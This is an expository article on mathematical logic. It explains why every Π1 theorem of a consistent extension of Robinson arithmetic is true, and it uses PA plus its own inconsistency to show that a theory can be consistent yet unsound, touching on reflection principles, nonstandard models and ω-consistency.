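# Trusting a consistent theory without believing its theorems: Π1 sentences, Löb's theorem and self-trust

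## Arithmetic sentences, formal theories and levels of trust

A formal theory is consistent when it proves no contradiction, and sound when everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Some consistent theories are not sound, but they are still useful. If a consistent theory contains a small amount of arithmetic, all its theorems of the form "every number passes this finite check" are true. A reasoner who believes only that the theory is consistent can therefore use it to establish claims of that form. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, prevents a consistent theory of ordinary strength from proving that all its own theorems of that form are true. This matters to anyone who has to decide whether to act on proofs that others, or a later self, will find.

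Suppose a mathematician, Anna, adds to the usual axioms of arithmetic a new axiom stating that a contradiction follows from the usual ones. The enlarged theory is a textbook example, and it appears as an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook. Anna is confident that the new axiom is false. Then a colleague uses the enlarged theory to derive Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Anna checks the derivation, finds no mistake, and concludes that the conjecture is true. She has rejected one of the theory's axioms and accepted one of its theorems on a principle that depends only on the logical form of the sentence, though her choice can look arbitrary.

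### Theories, proofs and theorems

A formal theory consists of a language with exact rules of grammar, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference. In *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, Smith (2007) stresses that a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a string of symbols is a sentence, whether a sentence is an axiom, and whether an array of sentences is a proof. The theory may have infinitely many axioms, as long as a machine can recognise them.

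A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom (of logic or of the theory) or follows from earlier formulas by a rule such as modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". A theorem of T is a sentence φ that is the last line of some proof in T, written T ⊢ φ. Because a machine can check whether a string of symbols is a proof, it can list the theorems of T by going through all finite strings and picking out the proofs. But a sentence that has not yet appeared on the list may appear later or never, and for most interesting theories there is no general procedure for determining which.

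This definition does not require the axioms to be true or consistent, though Smith remarks that we normally want them to be true. A theory T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic, this is equivalent to T not proving some fixed contradiction, written ⊥, and to there being at least one sentence that T does not prove, because everything follows from a contradiction. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture in an inconsistent theory therefore gives us no reason to believe the conjecture, since the same theory also proves that it is false.

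A consistent theory can have a false axiom. For example, the theory whose only axiom is 0 = 1 is consistent, because the axiom is true in a world with a single object named both 0 and 1. As a statement about numbers, however, the axiom is false.

### Truth of the standard numbers

Calling an axiom false requires an account of truth. The language of arithmetic has the symbol 0 for zero, a symbol S for the successor function (which takes each number to the next), the symbols +, × and =, and the usual logical symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), → ("if … then"), ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"). Every natural number has a numeral. For example, the numeral for three is SSS0.

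Smith defines truth starting with the simplest sentences. An equation without variables is true when both sides have the same value. "Not", "and" and the other connectives behave as they do in elementary logic. A sentence ∃x φ(x) is true when φ(n) is true for at least one number n, and ∀x φ(x) is true when φ(n) is true for every number n. The numbers here are the ordinary 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard numbers because the axioms of a theory usually hold of other structures too.

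This definition gives the conditions under which a sentence is true, but no method for finding out whether they hold. Arithmetical truth cannot be identified with provability from some well-chosen list of axioms, because by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements of its language neither provable nor refutable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Some philosophers object to the word "true" because they hold that numbers do not exist, and so that, strictly speaking, one plus two is not three. Smith replies that they may read "true" as "true within the arithmetical fiction" throughout, without harm to the proofs.

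### Q, PA and ZFC

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a weak theory that Raphael Robinson isolated in the early 1950s. It has seven axioms, which hold for all x and y:

1. 0 ≠ Sx
2. if Sx = Sy, then x = y
3. if x ≠ 0, then x = Sy for some y
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + Sy = S(x + y)
6. x × 0 = 0
7. x × Sy = (x × y) + x

These axioms are enough to calculate any particular sum or product. For 2 + 1, for instance, axiom 5 gives SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0), and axiom 4 turns the right-hand side into SSS0. But Q cannot prove many simple general laws. It proves 0 + n = n for each particular number n, but it does not prove ∀x (0 + x = x). Smith shows this by adding two extra objects, a and b, to the natural numbers. Each is its own successor. For every natural number n, a + n = a and b + n = b, and for every x in the enlarged structure, x + a = b and x + b = a. Axioms 1 to 5 still hold, and multiplication can be extended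 so that the last two hold as well. But 0 + a = b, so the general law fails in a structure where all the axioms hold, and therefore it cannot follow from them.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds the principle of induction. For every formula φ(x) of the language, PA has the axiom

φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(Sx)) → ∀x φ(x).

PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, and a machine can recognise them by their shape. With induction, PA can prove the law that Q could not, that 0 + x = x for every x. The law holds for 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If it holds for x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx, so it also holds for Sx. Logicians generally treat PA as the standard first-order theory of arithmetic.

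ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is far stronger and more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. Its axioms are about sets, not numbers, so arithmetic has to be translated into statements about sets. The empty set stands for 0, and each later number is the set of all the earlier ones, so 1 is the set whose only member is the empty set. Under a suitable translation, ZFC proves everything that PA proves. Logicians say that a theory contains a little arithmetic when it extends Q or when such a translation turns the theorems of Q into theorems of the theory. An arithmetical theorem of ZFC is a sentence of arithmetic whose translation ZFC proves.

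The theory with the single axiom 0 = 1 does not contain arithmetic in this sense, at least on the plain reading of its symbols. Adding Q to it produces a contradiction, because axiom 1 rules out 0 = 1.

### Bounded formulas and the forms Σ1, Π1 and Π2

Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by the unbounded searches they involve. A bounded quantifier ranges only over the numbers up to a stated limit, as in "for every x ≤ 100" or "for some y ≤ z". A bounded formula contains only bounded quantifiers. For example, "n is prime" can be written as a bounded formula: n is greater than 1, and for all y ≤ n and z ≤ n, if y × z = n then y or z is 1. Once a particular number replaces n, a finite computation determines whether the formula is true. Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, a set of lecture notes on the incompleteness theorems, builds the further classes by putting unbounded quantifiers in front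 of bounded formulas.

A Σ1 sentence has the form "for some x, δ(x)", where δ is bounded. The claim that a given computer program halts is an example, because the complete record of a run can be coded as a number, and the program halts if and only if some number codes a run of it that ends in a halt. A true Σ1 sentence can be verified by checking a single number, but checking numbers one by one will never show that a false one is false.

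A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, δ(x)", again with δ bounded. Goldbach's conjecture is an example: for every x, if x is even and greater than two, then there are primes p ≤ x and q ≤ x with p + q = x. Since p and q are at most x, the search for them is finite, and δ is bounded even though it contains "there are". A single counterexample would refute the conjecture, but checking finitely many numbers would not verify it. The negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1 and vice versa, so "this program never halts", the negation of the Σ1 sentence "this program halts", is Π1.

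The sentence may also begin with several quantifiers of the same kind, since they can be replaced by one. For example, "for some x and some y, δ" is true exactly when, for some z, there are x ≤ z and y ≤ z such that δ, and the second form has only one unbounded quantifier.

A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that δ(x, y)". The usual example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. It can be written as "for every x there is a y greater than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime". A finite check of a single number cannot refute such a sentence. To show that the conjecture fails at x = 1,000, one would have to rule out every larger y, of which there are infinitely many. Nor can a single y verify it, since there must be a suitable y for every x. A stronger conjecture that included a formula limiting how far beyond x one has to look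 would be a Π1 sentence, because the search for y would be bounded.

### Proofs as numbers

One of the sentences in Anna's example, "a contradiction follows from the usual axioms", is about proofs. A coding that Gödel introduced in 1931 turns it into a sentence of arithmetic. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2019) describes a version that first gives each symbol a number. A string of symbols with the numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on then has the code 2^a₁ × 3^a₂ × 5^a₃ and so on, with the successive primes as bases. If 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 2, the code of the formula 0 = 0 is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since every number has only one factorization into primes, one can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, and the same method combines their codes into one number.

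Proof-checking thereby becomes a calculation. Given two numbers x and y, one factorizes x, reads off the lines, checks that each is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and compares the last line with the formula whose code is y. Because this is a mechanical check, there is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) that is true exactly when x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y. One can choose it so that, at the cost of perhaps another leading "for some", the sentence

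□T φ, that is, "for some x, Prf_T(x, the code of φ)",

is Σ1. It is true exactly when T proves φ, and a single number, the code of the proof, verifies it. The notation can mislead: *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that φ itself does not occur in □T φ, only the numeral for its code.

The consistency of T is expressed by the sentence Con(T), the negation of □T ⊥. It amounts to "for every number x, x does not code a proof of a contradiction in T", so it is Π1, like Goldbach's conjecture, and a single counterexample would refute it.

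Three statements sound alike but mean different things. T ⊢ φ states, in English or another language for talking about theories, that T proves φ. □T φ is a sentence of arithmetic that is true when T proves φ. T ⊢ □T φ states that T proves that arithmetic sentence. Anna's theory shows why the third needs separate treatment. Its additional axiom is □PA ⊥, so it proves that PA proves a contradiction, but this does not make PA inconsistent.

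### Levels of trust

With these definitions, we can say exactly what someone who trusts a theory believes. Three levels of trust matter here, listed from least to most demanding.

The least demanding level of trust in T is the belief that T is consistent. This belief is about which strings of symbols the rules of T will produce, and it implies no view about what the symbols stand for. A person can therefore hold it while thinking that the axioms of T are false, or that they are about nothing at all.

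A more demanding belief is that T is Σ1-sound, meaning that its Σ1 theorems are true. Whenever such a theory proves that some number has a checkable property, some standard number does have it. If it proves that a program halts, for example, the program will in fact stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this 1-consistency and also gives a version that avoids the word "true". In that version, T never proves "for some x, δ(x)" while also proving, for each number n separately, that n does not satisfy δ. Similarly, a theory is Π1-sound when all its Π1 theorems are true.

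The strongest of the three is the belief that T is sound, meaning that all its arithmetical theorems are true. Soundness in this sense doesn't require T's other theorems to be true. Someone can doubt that infinite sets exist and still believe that everything ZFC proves about the natural numbers is true.

The levels also differ in how they can be stated in arithmetic. Consistency is the single Π1 sentence Con(T). Σ1-soundness is the single Π2 sentence "for every proof in T of a Σ1 sentence, there is a number that verifies the sentence". Full soundness cannot be stated in a single sentence, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences. The best one can do is list the infinitely many conditionals "if □T φ, then φ", one for each φ. Logicians call this list a reflection principle.

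Anna trusts PA, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem she thinks her theory is consistent. She denies that it is Σ1-sound, because the axiom she added is a Σ1 sentence that she believes is false. The theorem she accepts, Goldbach's conjecture, is Π1.

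## Why every Π1 theorem of a consistent theory is true

Anna accepts Goldbach's conjecture because a counterexample would make her theory inconsistent. If some even number greater than two were not the sum of two primes, a finite calculation would show it, and that calculation could be written out as a proof in her theory. The theory would then prove both that this number is an exception and, by her colleague's derivation, that there are no exceptions. The argument depends on the claim that even Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory, contains a proof for every such calculation.

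### What Q can calculate

A theory is Σ1-complete if it proves every true Σ1 sentence. Smith's *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* proves that Q is Σ1-complete by starting with equations and working up to longer sentences. The aim at each stage is to show that Q proves the true sentences and refutes the false ones, that is, proves their negations.

For equations, this means finding the value of each side. Axioms 4 and 5 reduce any addition to repeated applications of the successor function, and axioms 6 and 7 reduce multiplication to addition. For example, axiom 7 turns 2 × 3 into (2 × 2) + 2, 2 × 2 into (2 × 1) + 2, and 2 × 1 into (2 × 0) + 2. Axiom 6 gives 2 × 0 = 0, and adding 2 three times gives 6. If a term has nested brackets, one replaces the innermost pair with its numeral first. Q proves every true equation between terms without variables because it proves both sides equal to the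 same numeral. To refute a false one, such as 4 = 2, one removes an S from each side by axiom 2 until the equation reads SS0 = 0, which contradicts axiom 1.

Inequalities work similarly. The language of arithmetic has no symbol for "less than or equal to", so Smith defines x ≤ y as "for some v, v + x = y". Q proves 2 ≤ 4 because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. Q also refutes 4 ≤ 2. Suppose v + 4 = 2. Since v + 4 is S(v + 3) by axiom 5, axiom 2 gives v + 3 = 1, and the same two steps give v + 2 = 0. But v + 2 is S(v + 1), and by axiom 1 no successor is 0.

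Bounded quantifiers need more care, because Q has to prove, for example, that only 0, 1 and 2 are less than or equal to 2. Some models of Q contain extra objects, like the a and b that make "0 + x = x" fail, and the proof has to rule these out. Suppose x ≤ 2, so v + x = 2 for some v. By axiom 3, either x is 0 or x is Sy for some y. If x = Sy, then S(v + y) = 2, so v + y = 1. Again, y is either 0 or Sz for some z, and if y = Sz, then v + z = 0. This z must be 0, because otherwise v + z would be a successor. So x is 0, 1 or 2. The same reasoning works for any numeral in place of 2, although the proof gets longer as the number grows.

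In the model with a and b, v + a = b and v + b = a for every v. These sums are never ordinary numbers, so neither a nor b is less than or equal to any ordinary number. This is why Q can prove "0 + x = x for every x ≤ 1,000" but not "0 + x = x for every x".

Since Q proves that 0, 1, ..., n are the only numbers up to n, we can replace a bounded quantifier with a finite list of cases. "For every x ≤ 2, φ(x)" is equivalent in Q to "φ(0) and φ(1) and φ(2)", and "for some x ≤ 2, φ(x)" is equivalent to the same list with "or". Expanding the quantifiers one after another reduces any bounded sentence to equations and inequalities joined by "not", "and" and "or". Q proves or refutes each equation and inequality correctly, so by elementary logic it also proves or refutes the whole sentence correctly. This argument is an induction on the complexity of the sentence. Q has no induction axioms, but the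 argument doesn't require them, because we use induction to reason about Q and not within Q's proofs.

Q also proves every true Σ1 sentence "for some x, δ(x)", where δ is bounded. Since the sentence is true, some number n satisfies δ. Then δ(n) is a true bounded sentence, so Q proves it, and "for some x, δ(x)" follows by logic. For example, Q proves "there is an even prime" using the number 2. It proves that 2 is even from 2 × 1 = 2, and that 2 is prime by going through the nine pairs of numbers up to 2 and finding that only 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 equal 2. In the same way, if a computer program halts, Q proves that it halts, even if the run is so long that no one could write the proof down.

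### The main result

If a consistent theory T extends Q and proves the Π1 sentence "for every x, δ(x)", then that sentence is true.

Suppose T proves the Π1 sentence "for every x, δ(x)", but the sentence is false. Then δ(n) is false for some number n, so the bounded sentence ¬δ(n) is true. Q proves every true bounded sentence, so T proves ¬δ(n) because it extends Q. But T also proves δ(n), which follows from "for every x, δ(x)". This is impossible if T is consistent.

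The proof does not depend on how the theorem is derived in T. The derivation may use false axioms, or axioms about infinite sets that have no bearing on numbers. A machine need not be able to recognise T's axioms either, though it can for every theory we can actually use. The argument is also constructive in one respect, since anyone with a ZFC proof of Goldbach's conjecture and an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes could combine them into an explicit proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

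Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, which is false and counts as Π1 because putting "for every x" in front of it doesn't change its meaning. An inconsistent theory is therefore not Π1-sound. So for theories that extend Q, consistency and Π1-soundness are the same property. Smith calls the result "a really rather remarkable observation", because a claim about which strings of symbols a theory produces implies something about numbers.

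The result guarantees that the Π1 theorems of a consistent theory are true, but not that every true Π1 sentence is a theorem. For example, Q does not prove the true Π1 sentence "0 + x = x for every x". The proof also doesn't work for Σ1 theorems, because the negation of a false Σ1 sentence is a true Π1 sentence, which Q may not prove. Anna's theory, for instance, has a Σ1 axiom that is false if PA is consistent.

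### A false conjecture with a large counterexample

One claim about the odd numbers above 1 is that each is a prime plus twice a square, counting 0 as a square. Odd primes satisfy this trivially, and other examples are 9 = 7 + 2 × 1² and 15 = 13 + 2 × 1². The claim holds for all 2,887 odd numbers from 3 to 5,775, and someone who had checked them all might well expect it to hold for the rest, but it fails at 5,777.

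The claim is a Π1 sentence, because it can be written as "for every x, if x is odd and greater than 1, then for some p ≤ x and some k ≤ x, p is prime and x = p + 2 × k × k". To show that 5,777 is a counterexample, we have to show that 5,777 − 2k² is not prime for any k. Since 2 × 54² = 5,832 is greater than 5,777, we only need to check the 54 values of k from 0 to 53.

Most of them are multiples of 3. If k is not a multiple of 3, then k² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so 2k² leaves a remainder of 2. Since 5,777 also leaves a remainder of 2, the difference is a multiple of 3. This covers 36 values of k, and the smallest difference among them is 159, so none of the differences is 3 itself. Seven more values of k (6, 9, 21, 24, 36, 39 and 51) give multiples of 5, the smallest of which is 575. The other eleven have the following factors:

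| k | 5,777 − 2k² | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,777 | 53 × 109 |
| 3 | 5,759 | 13 × 443 |
| 12 | 5,489 | 11 × 499 |
| 15 | 5,327 | 7 × 761 |
| 18 | 5,129 | 23 × 223 |
| 27 | 4,319 | 7 × 617 |
| 30 | 3,977 | 41 × 97 |
| 33 | 3,599 | 59 × 61 |
| 42 | 2,249 | 13 × 173 |
| 45 | 1,727 | 11 × 157 |
| 48 | 1,169 | 7 × 167 |

None of the 54 numbers is prime, so the claim is false.

A proof in Q can treat each k separately, so it does not need the general remark about remainders. For example, when k = 53, it needs only the equation 3 × 53 = 159 to show that 159 is not prime. For each k from 54 to 5,777, which the formula also allows, the proof calculates 2 × k × k and shows that the result is greater than 5,777. The full proof would be very long, because the numeral for 5,777 alone contains 5,777 copies of S, but it is finite and uses only the seven axioms.

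Since Q refutes the claim, so does every theory that extends Q. No consistent extension of Q can therefore prove it, whatever its other axioms are. If someone announced a proof of the claim in PA or in Anna's theory, we would know that either the proof contained a mistake or the theory was inconsistent.

### How much arithmetic the theory needs

Consistency alone does not guarantee that a theory's Π1 theorems are true. The theory whose only axiom is "for every x and every y, x = y" is consistent, because it holds in a world with one object, but it proves the false sentence 0 = 1. The proof of the main result fails for this theory at the step where T must prove the true sentence 0 ≠ 1, which Q proves but this theory does not.

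On the other hand, Q is more than the result requires. The proof used only the fact that Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, and some weaker theories do this too. Kurahashi and Visser (2023), in *Certified Σ1-sentences*, discuss one called R, which Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson introduced in 1953. R has infinitely many axioms, most of them about particular numbers. For all numbers m and n, it has as axioms:

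- the equation that gives the correct value of m + n
- the equation that gives the correct value of m × n
- m ≠ n, whenever m and n are different
- for every x, if x ≤ n, then x is one of 0, 1, …, n
- for every x, x ≤ n or n ≤ x

The proof for Q established all of these facts except the last, which Q also proves. R takes all of them as axioms and leaves out general laws such as "x + 0 = x for every x".

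Even R is slightly stronger than Σ1-completeness requires. If we replace its last axiom with only the true sentences of the form m ≤ n, where m and n are numerals, we get a weaker theory, R₀. Kurahashi and Visser report a result of Vítězslav Švejdar that a theory in the language of arithmetic (with ≤ as a basic symbol) is Σ1-complete if and only if it proves the axioms of R₀. By the same argument as before, every consistent theory that includes R₀ is Π1-sound.

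If a theory does not contain R₀, its consistency does not guarantee that its Π1 theorems are true, though they may be. For example, a theory with no axioms proves only logical truths, and those are true of the numbers. Q remains the usual choice because it has only seven axioms.

### Set theories

The result also applies to ZFC, which contains Q only through a translation. Kurahashi and Visser define a translation of one language into another by a formula that picks out the objects that stand for the original ones, and a formula for each basic symbol. The translation keeps "not", "and" and "if … then" unchanged and restricts the quantifiers to the chosen objects. In ZFC, "for every number x" becomes "for every set x, if x is one of the sets that stand for numbers". A translation is an interpretation of Q in ZFC if it turns every theorem of Q into a theorem of ZFC.

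Now suppose that ZFC is consistent and proves the translation of a Π1 sentence "for every x, δ(x)". If the sentence were false, Q would prove ¬δ(n) for some number n. ZFC would then prove the translation of ¬δ(n), which is the negation of the translation of δ(n). But ZFC would also prove the translation of δ(n), because it follows from the translated Π1 sentence. ZFC would then be inconsistent, so the Π1 sentence must be true.

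The arithmetical sentences whose translations ZFC proves form a theory that extends Q and is consistent if ZFC is. The main result then applies to this theory.

The argument assumes nothing about what sets are or whether any exist. It also works for any sequence of sets chosen to stand for the numbers, not just the usual one, provided that the theorems of Q are still theorems under that choice. Smith makes a similar point about his definition of "extends", which requires only that T prove every string of symbols that Q proves, not that T give those symbols their usual meaning.

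No translation of this kind works for the theory in which all things are equal. Each of its models has only one object, but every model of Q has infinitely many, since axioms 1 and 2 make 0, S0, SS0 and so on all different.

### The result as a theorem of arithmetic

The proof of the main result above is an ordinary mathematical argument about T, but it can also be carried out inside a formal theory of arithmetic. The usual choice is elementary arithmetic, or EA. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) describes EA as a theory with symbols for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and 2ˣ. Its axioms are the basic laws for these symbols and induction for bounded formulas. EA is much weaker than PA.

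The Π1 reflection principle for T is the list of all sentences

□T φ → φ, where φ is Π1.

The local Π1 reflection schema for T expresses that the Π1 theorems of T are true. It contains the sentence "if T proves π, then π" for each Π1 sentence π. If T extends Q and has axioms a machine can recognise, this schema is equivalent to Con(T) over EA.

We derive reflection from Con(T) in EA. Suppose that T proves "for every x, δ(x)" but δ fails at some n. The calculation showing that δ fails at n is a proof in Q, and hence in T, so □T ¬δ(n). Since T proves the universal statement, we also have □T δ(n). Together these give □T ⊥, which contradicts Con(T). So δ holds at every n.

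For the other direction, reflection applied to the sentence 0 = 1 gives □T(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since EA proves 0 ≠ 1, it follows that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con(T).

The step from "δ fails at n" to "T proves that δ fails at n" uses the function 2ˣ. The second statement means that some number codes a proof in T that δ fails at n. This number is large because the proof contains the numeral for n, which in Q is n copies of S followed by 0. If we code strings by multiplying powers of successive primes, as Gödel did, the code of this numeral alone is greater than 2ⁿ. Induction for bounded formulas does not prove that 2ˣ exists for every x, so EA adds this as an axiom.

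A weaker theory is enough if the coding is more economical and the class of formulas is narrower. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) states the equivalence for the theory S¹₂, which does not prove that 2ˣ always exists. The reflection principle in that paper covers only sentences of the form "for every x, δ(x)" where, roughly, a computer can check δ(x) in time polynomial in the number of digits of x. Consistency is itself a sentence of this kind, because a computer can quickly check whether a given string is a proof of a contradiction.

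The same work distinguishes two versions of reflection. Local reflection consists of the conditionals above, one for each sentence. Uniform reflection also covers formulas with a free variable. For each formula φ(x), it states that, for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) holds. Uniform reflection is strictly stronger than local reflection over EA when φ may be any formula, but both are equivalent to consistency when restricted to the Π1-type sentences just described.

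The instances of a Π1 sentence also show why consistency is enough. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* cites a general fact about EA, that uniform reflection for Πₙ₊₁ formulas is equivalent to uniform reflection for Σₙ formulas. When n is 0, Π1 reflection is equivalent to reflection for bounded formulas. If T proves that every number passes a check, T also proves, for each number, that the number passes. If these bounded theorems are all true, so is the Π1 sentence. A consistent theory that extends Q has no false bounded theorems, because Q refutes every false bounded sentence.

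Reflection is a much stronger assumption for more complex sentences. A Σ2 sentence has the form "for some x, for every y, δ(x, y)". According to *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014), extending EA with uniform reflection for its own Σ2 theorems gives a theory equivalent to Q with induction for all Σ1 formulas. So trusting EA's Σ2 theorems in this way adds new induction axioms, while trusting its Π1 theorems adds only the sentence Con(EA).

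What EA proves is the equivalence, and not Con(T) itself. Someone who doubts that T is consistent gets no reassurance from it.

### Π1 sentences that a theory cannot refute

The completeness of Q also implies that if T extends Q and does not refute a Π1 sentence φ, then φ is true. If φ were false, its negation would be a true Σ1 sentence, up to a simple rearrangement of quantifiers. Q would then prove the negation, so T would refute φ.

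For example, if someone showed that PA can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, it would follow that the conjecture is true, because PA could refute it if there were a counterexample. The same result about the twin prime conjecture would not settle it in this way, because that conjecture is Π2 and no single number would refute it.

However, showing that PA does not refute a Π1 sentence is at least as hard as proving the sentence. For example, "PA does not refute Goldbach's conjecture" means that no number codes a PA proof of the conjecture's negation. This is itself a Π1 sentence, so no finite search through proofs can verify it. EA can also formalise the argument above, so any theory that includes EA and proves that PA does not refute the conjecture also proves the conjecture.

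Conversely, every true Π1 sentence is consistent with T if the axioms of T are true, because a theory with true axioms never refutes a true sentence. This can fail if T has a false axiom. For example, Anna's theory refutes Con(PA), a Π1 sentence she believes. The axioms of Q are true of the natural numbers, so Smith can conclude that a Π1 sentence is true if and only if it is consistent with Q.

Smith illustrates this by adding Goldbach's conjecture to Q as an eighth axiom. The resulting theory is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true. No one knows whether it is true, so no one knows whether these eight short axioms are consistent. A general method for deciding whether a finite list of axioms is consistent would settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other Π1 sentence, but Smith later proves in his book that no such method exists.

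## What a consistent theory can still get wrong

The consistency of Anna's theory, A, gives her no reason to believe its theorems that are not Π1. One of these is its extra axiom, ¬Con(PA). If A is consistent, this axiom is false, because any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in A.

### PA plus its own inconsistency

To show that A is consistent if PA is, suppose that A proves a contradiction. Then PA alone proves that ¬Con(PA) leads to a contradiction, and so PA proves Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this can happen only if PA is inconsistent.

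The extra axiom is the Σ1 sentence "some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA". Consider a program that checks each natural number in order and halts when it finds one that codes such a proof. A proves that this program halts. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, and anyone who relied on the theorem would wait forever.

Running the program for a while would not expose the mistake. For each number n, A also proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA, since Q can carry out the check. These theorems do not contradict the axiom, because a proof can use only finitely many of them, and ruling out finitely many numbers leaves open that the search succeeds at a later one.

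However, A does not prove that the program halts within a trillion steps, or within any other stated number of steps, because each such sentence is bounded and false, and Q refutes every false bounded sentence. So if A proved that some other program halts within a trillion steps, Anna could believe it.

A consistent theory can still be unsound. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* gave PA + ¬Con(PA) as the classic example. This was a reply to another participant, who had argued that if PA proves a false sentence p, then ¬p is true, so PA also proves ¬p and is inconsistent. The reply pointed out that the falsity of p does not make ¬p a theorem. The argument works when p is Π1, because Q proves the negation of every false Π1 sentence.

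### Nonstandard numbers

Every consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. In a model of A, some object c satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of a contradiction in PA". But c is not 0, 1, 2 or any other standard number, since A proves of each of these that it codes no such proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same reasoning to show that some models of arithmetic must contain "infinite" elements, called nonstandard numbers, that come after all the natural numbers.

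Since A proves that 0, 1, …, n are the only numbers up to n, c is greater than every standard number. It has a predecessor c − 1, which has a predecessor c − 2, and so on. None of these is standard, because otherwise c would be standard too. Unlike the objects a and b in the earlier model of Q, c satisfies all the laws that PA proves, including 0 + x = x.

If we decode c in the model as we would an ordinary code, we get a "proof" with a nonstandard number of symbols. It is not a finite sequence of formulas, so no one could write it down. In this model, the formula for "x codes a proof of a contradiction in PA" is true only of certain nonstandard numbers, and the search program halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

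This also explains why the Π1 theorems are safe. Every model of a theory that extends Q contains the standard numbers, and bounded formulas about those numbers have their usual truth values in the model. If every object in the model satisfies a bounded formula, so does every standard number. But if some object satisfies it, that object may be nonstandard.

### From one level of trust to the next

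Σ1 and Π1 sentences begin a longer series, which *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) defines in the usual way. Σ0 and Π0 formulas are the bounded formulas. A Σₙ₊₁ formula has "for some x" in front of a Πₙ formula, and a Πₙ₊₁ formula has "for every x" in front of a Σₙ formula. So a Π3 sentence has the form "for every x, for some y, for every z, δ(x, y, z)".

If a theory is Σ1-sound, its Π2 theorems are true as well. Suppose such a theory proves the twin prime conjecture. Then for each number n it also proves "for some y greater than n, y and y + 2 are both prime". Each of these sentences is Σ1 and therefore true, so the conjecture is true.

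The same argument works at every level. Assadi and Salehi (2020) point out in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* that a theory is Σₙ-sound if and only if it is Πₙ₊₁-sound. Πₙ₊₁-soundness implies Σₙ-soundness because a Σₙ sentence becomes Πₙ₊₁ when we put a redundant "for every x" in front of it. For extensions of Q, consistency is equivalent to Σ₀-soundness, where Σ₀ sentences have only bounded quantifiers.

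Πₙ-soundness does not guarantee Σₙ-soundness. The theory A is Π1-sound but not Σ1-sound, and Assadi and Salehi cite proofs that for every n, some Σₙ-sound theories are not Σₙ₊₁-sound.

T is Σₙ-sound exactly when it is consistent with the set of all true Πₙ sentences. If T proves a false Σₙ sentence, its negation is a true Πₙ sentence that contradicts T. Conversely, if T is inconsistent with the set, a proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of the true Πₙ sentences. These combine into a single true Πₙ sentence, and T proves its negation, which is a false Σₙ sentence.

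Assadi and Salehi also identify a condition between consistency and Σ1-soundness, namely that T + Con(T) is consistent, which means that T does not prove its own inconsistency. The theory A fails this condition because it proves both that PA is inconsistent and that A contains PA.

A theory may satisfy the condition and still have a false Σ1 theorem. Let U be PA plus the axiom "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent", which is a false Σ1 sentence if PA is sound. PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA). U's axiom follows from ¬Con(PA), so PA also proves that U is consistent if PA is. If U proved its own inconsistency, it would therefore prove ¬Con(PA). By contraposition, PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

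### 1-consistency and ω-consistency

Gödel's original proof of the first incompleteness theorem assumed ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula φ(x), it proves "for some x, φ(x)" and also proves ¬φ(0), ¬φ(1), ¬φ(2) and so on for every standard number. Otherwise it is ω-consistent. Every sound theory is ω-consistent, because "for some x, φ(x)" is false when every ¬φ(n) is true. A is ω-inconsistent, as we can see by taking φ(x) to be "x codes a proof of a contradiction in PA".

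A theory is 1-consistent if there is no bounded formula δ for which it proves both "for some x, δ(x)" and ¬δ(n) for every number n. For extensions of Q, this is equivalent to Σ1-soundness. Suppose T extends Q and proves a false sentence "for some x, δ(x)", with δ bounded. Then every ¬δ(n) is true, and T proves it because Q proves all true bounded sentences, so T is not 1-consistent. Conversely, suppose T is consistent and proves both "for some x, δ(x)" and every ¬δ(n). Then each ¬δ(n) is true, since otherwise T would also prove δ(n), so T has proved a false Σ1 sentence.

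*On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (Salehi, 2022) gives another example of ω-inconsistency. It starts with a weak theory of arithmetic that cannot prove induction for some formula φ, and adds the negation of that induction axiom. The new theory proves φ(0) and that φ(x) implies φ(Sx) for every x. So it proves φ(1), φ(2) and every later instance, but it also proves that φ fails for some number.

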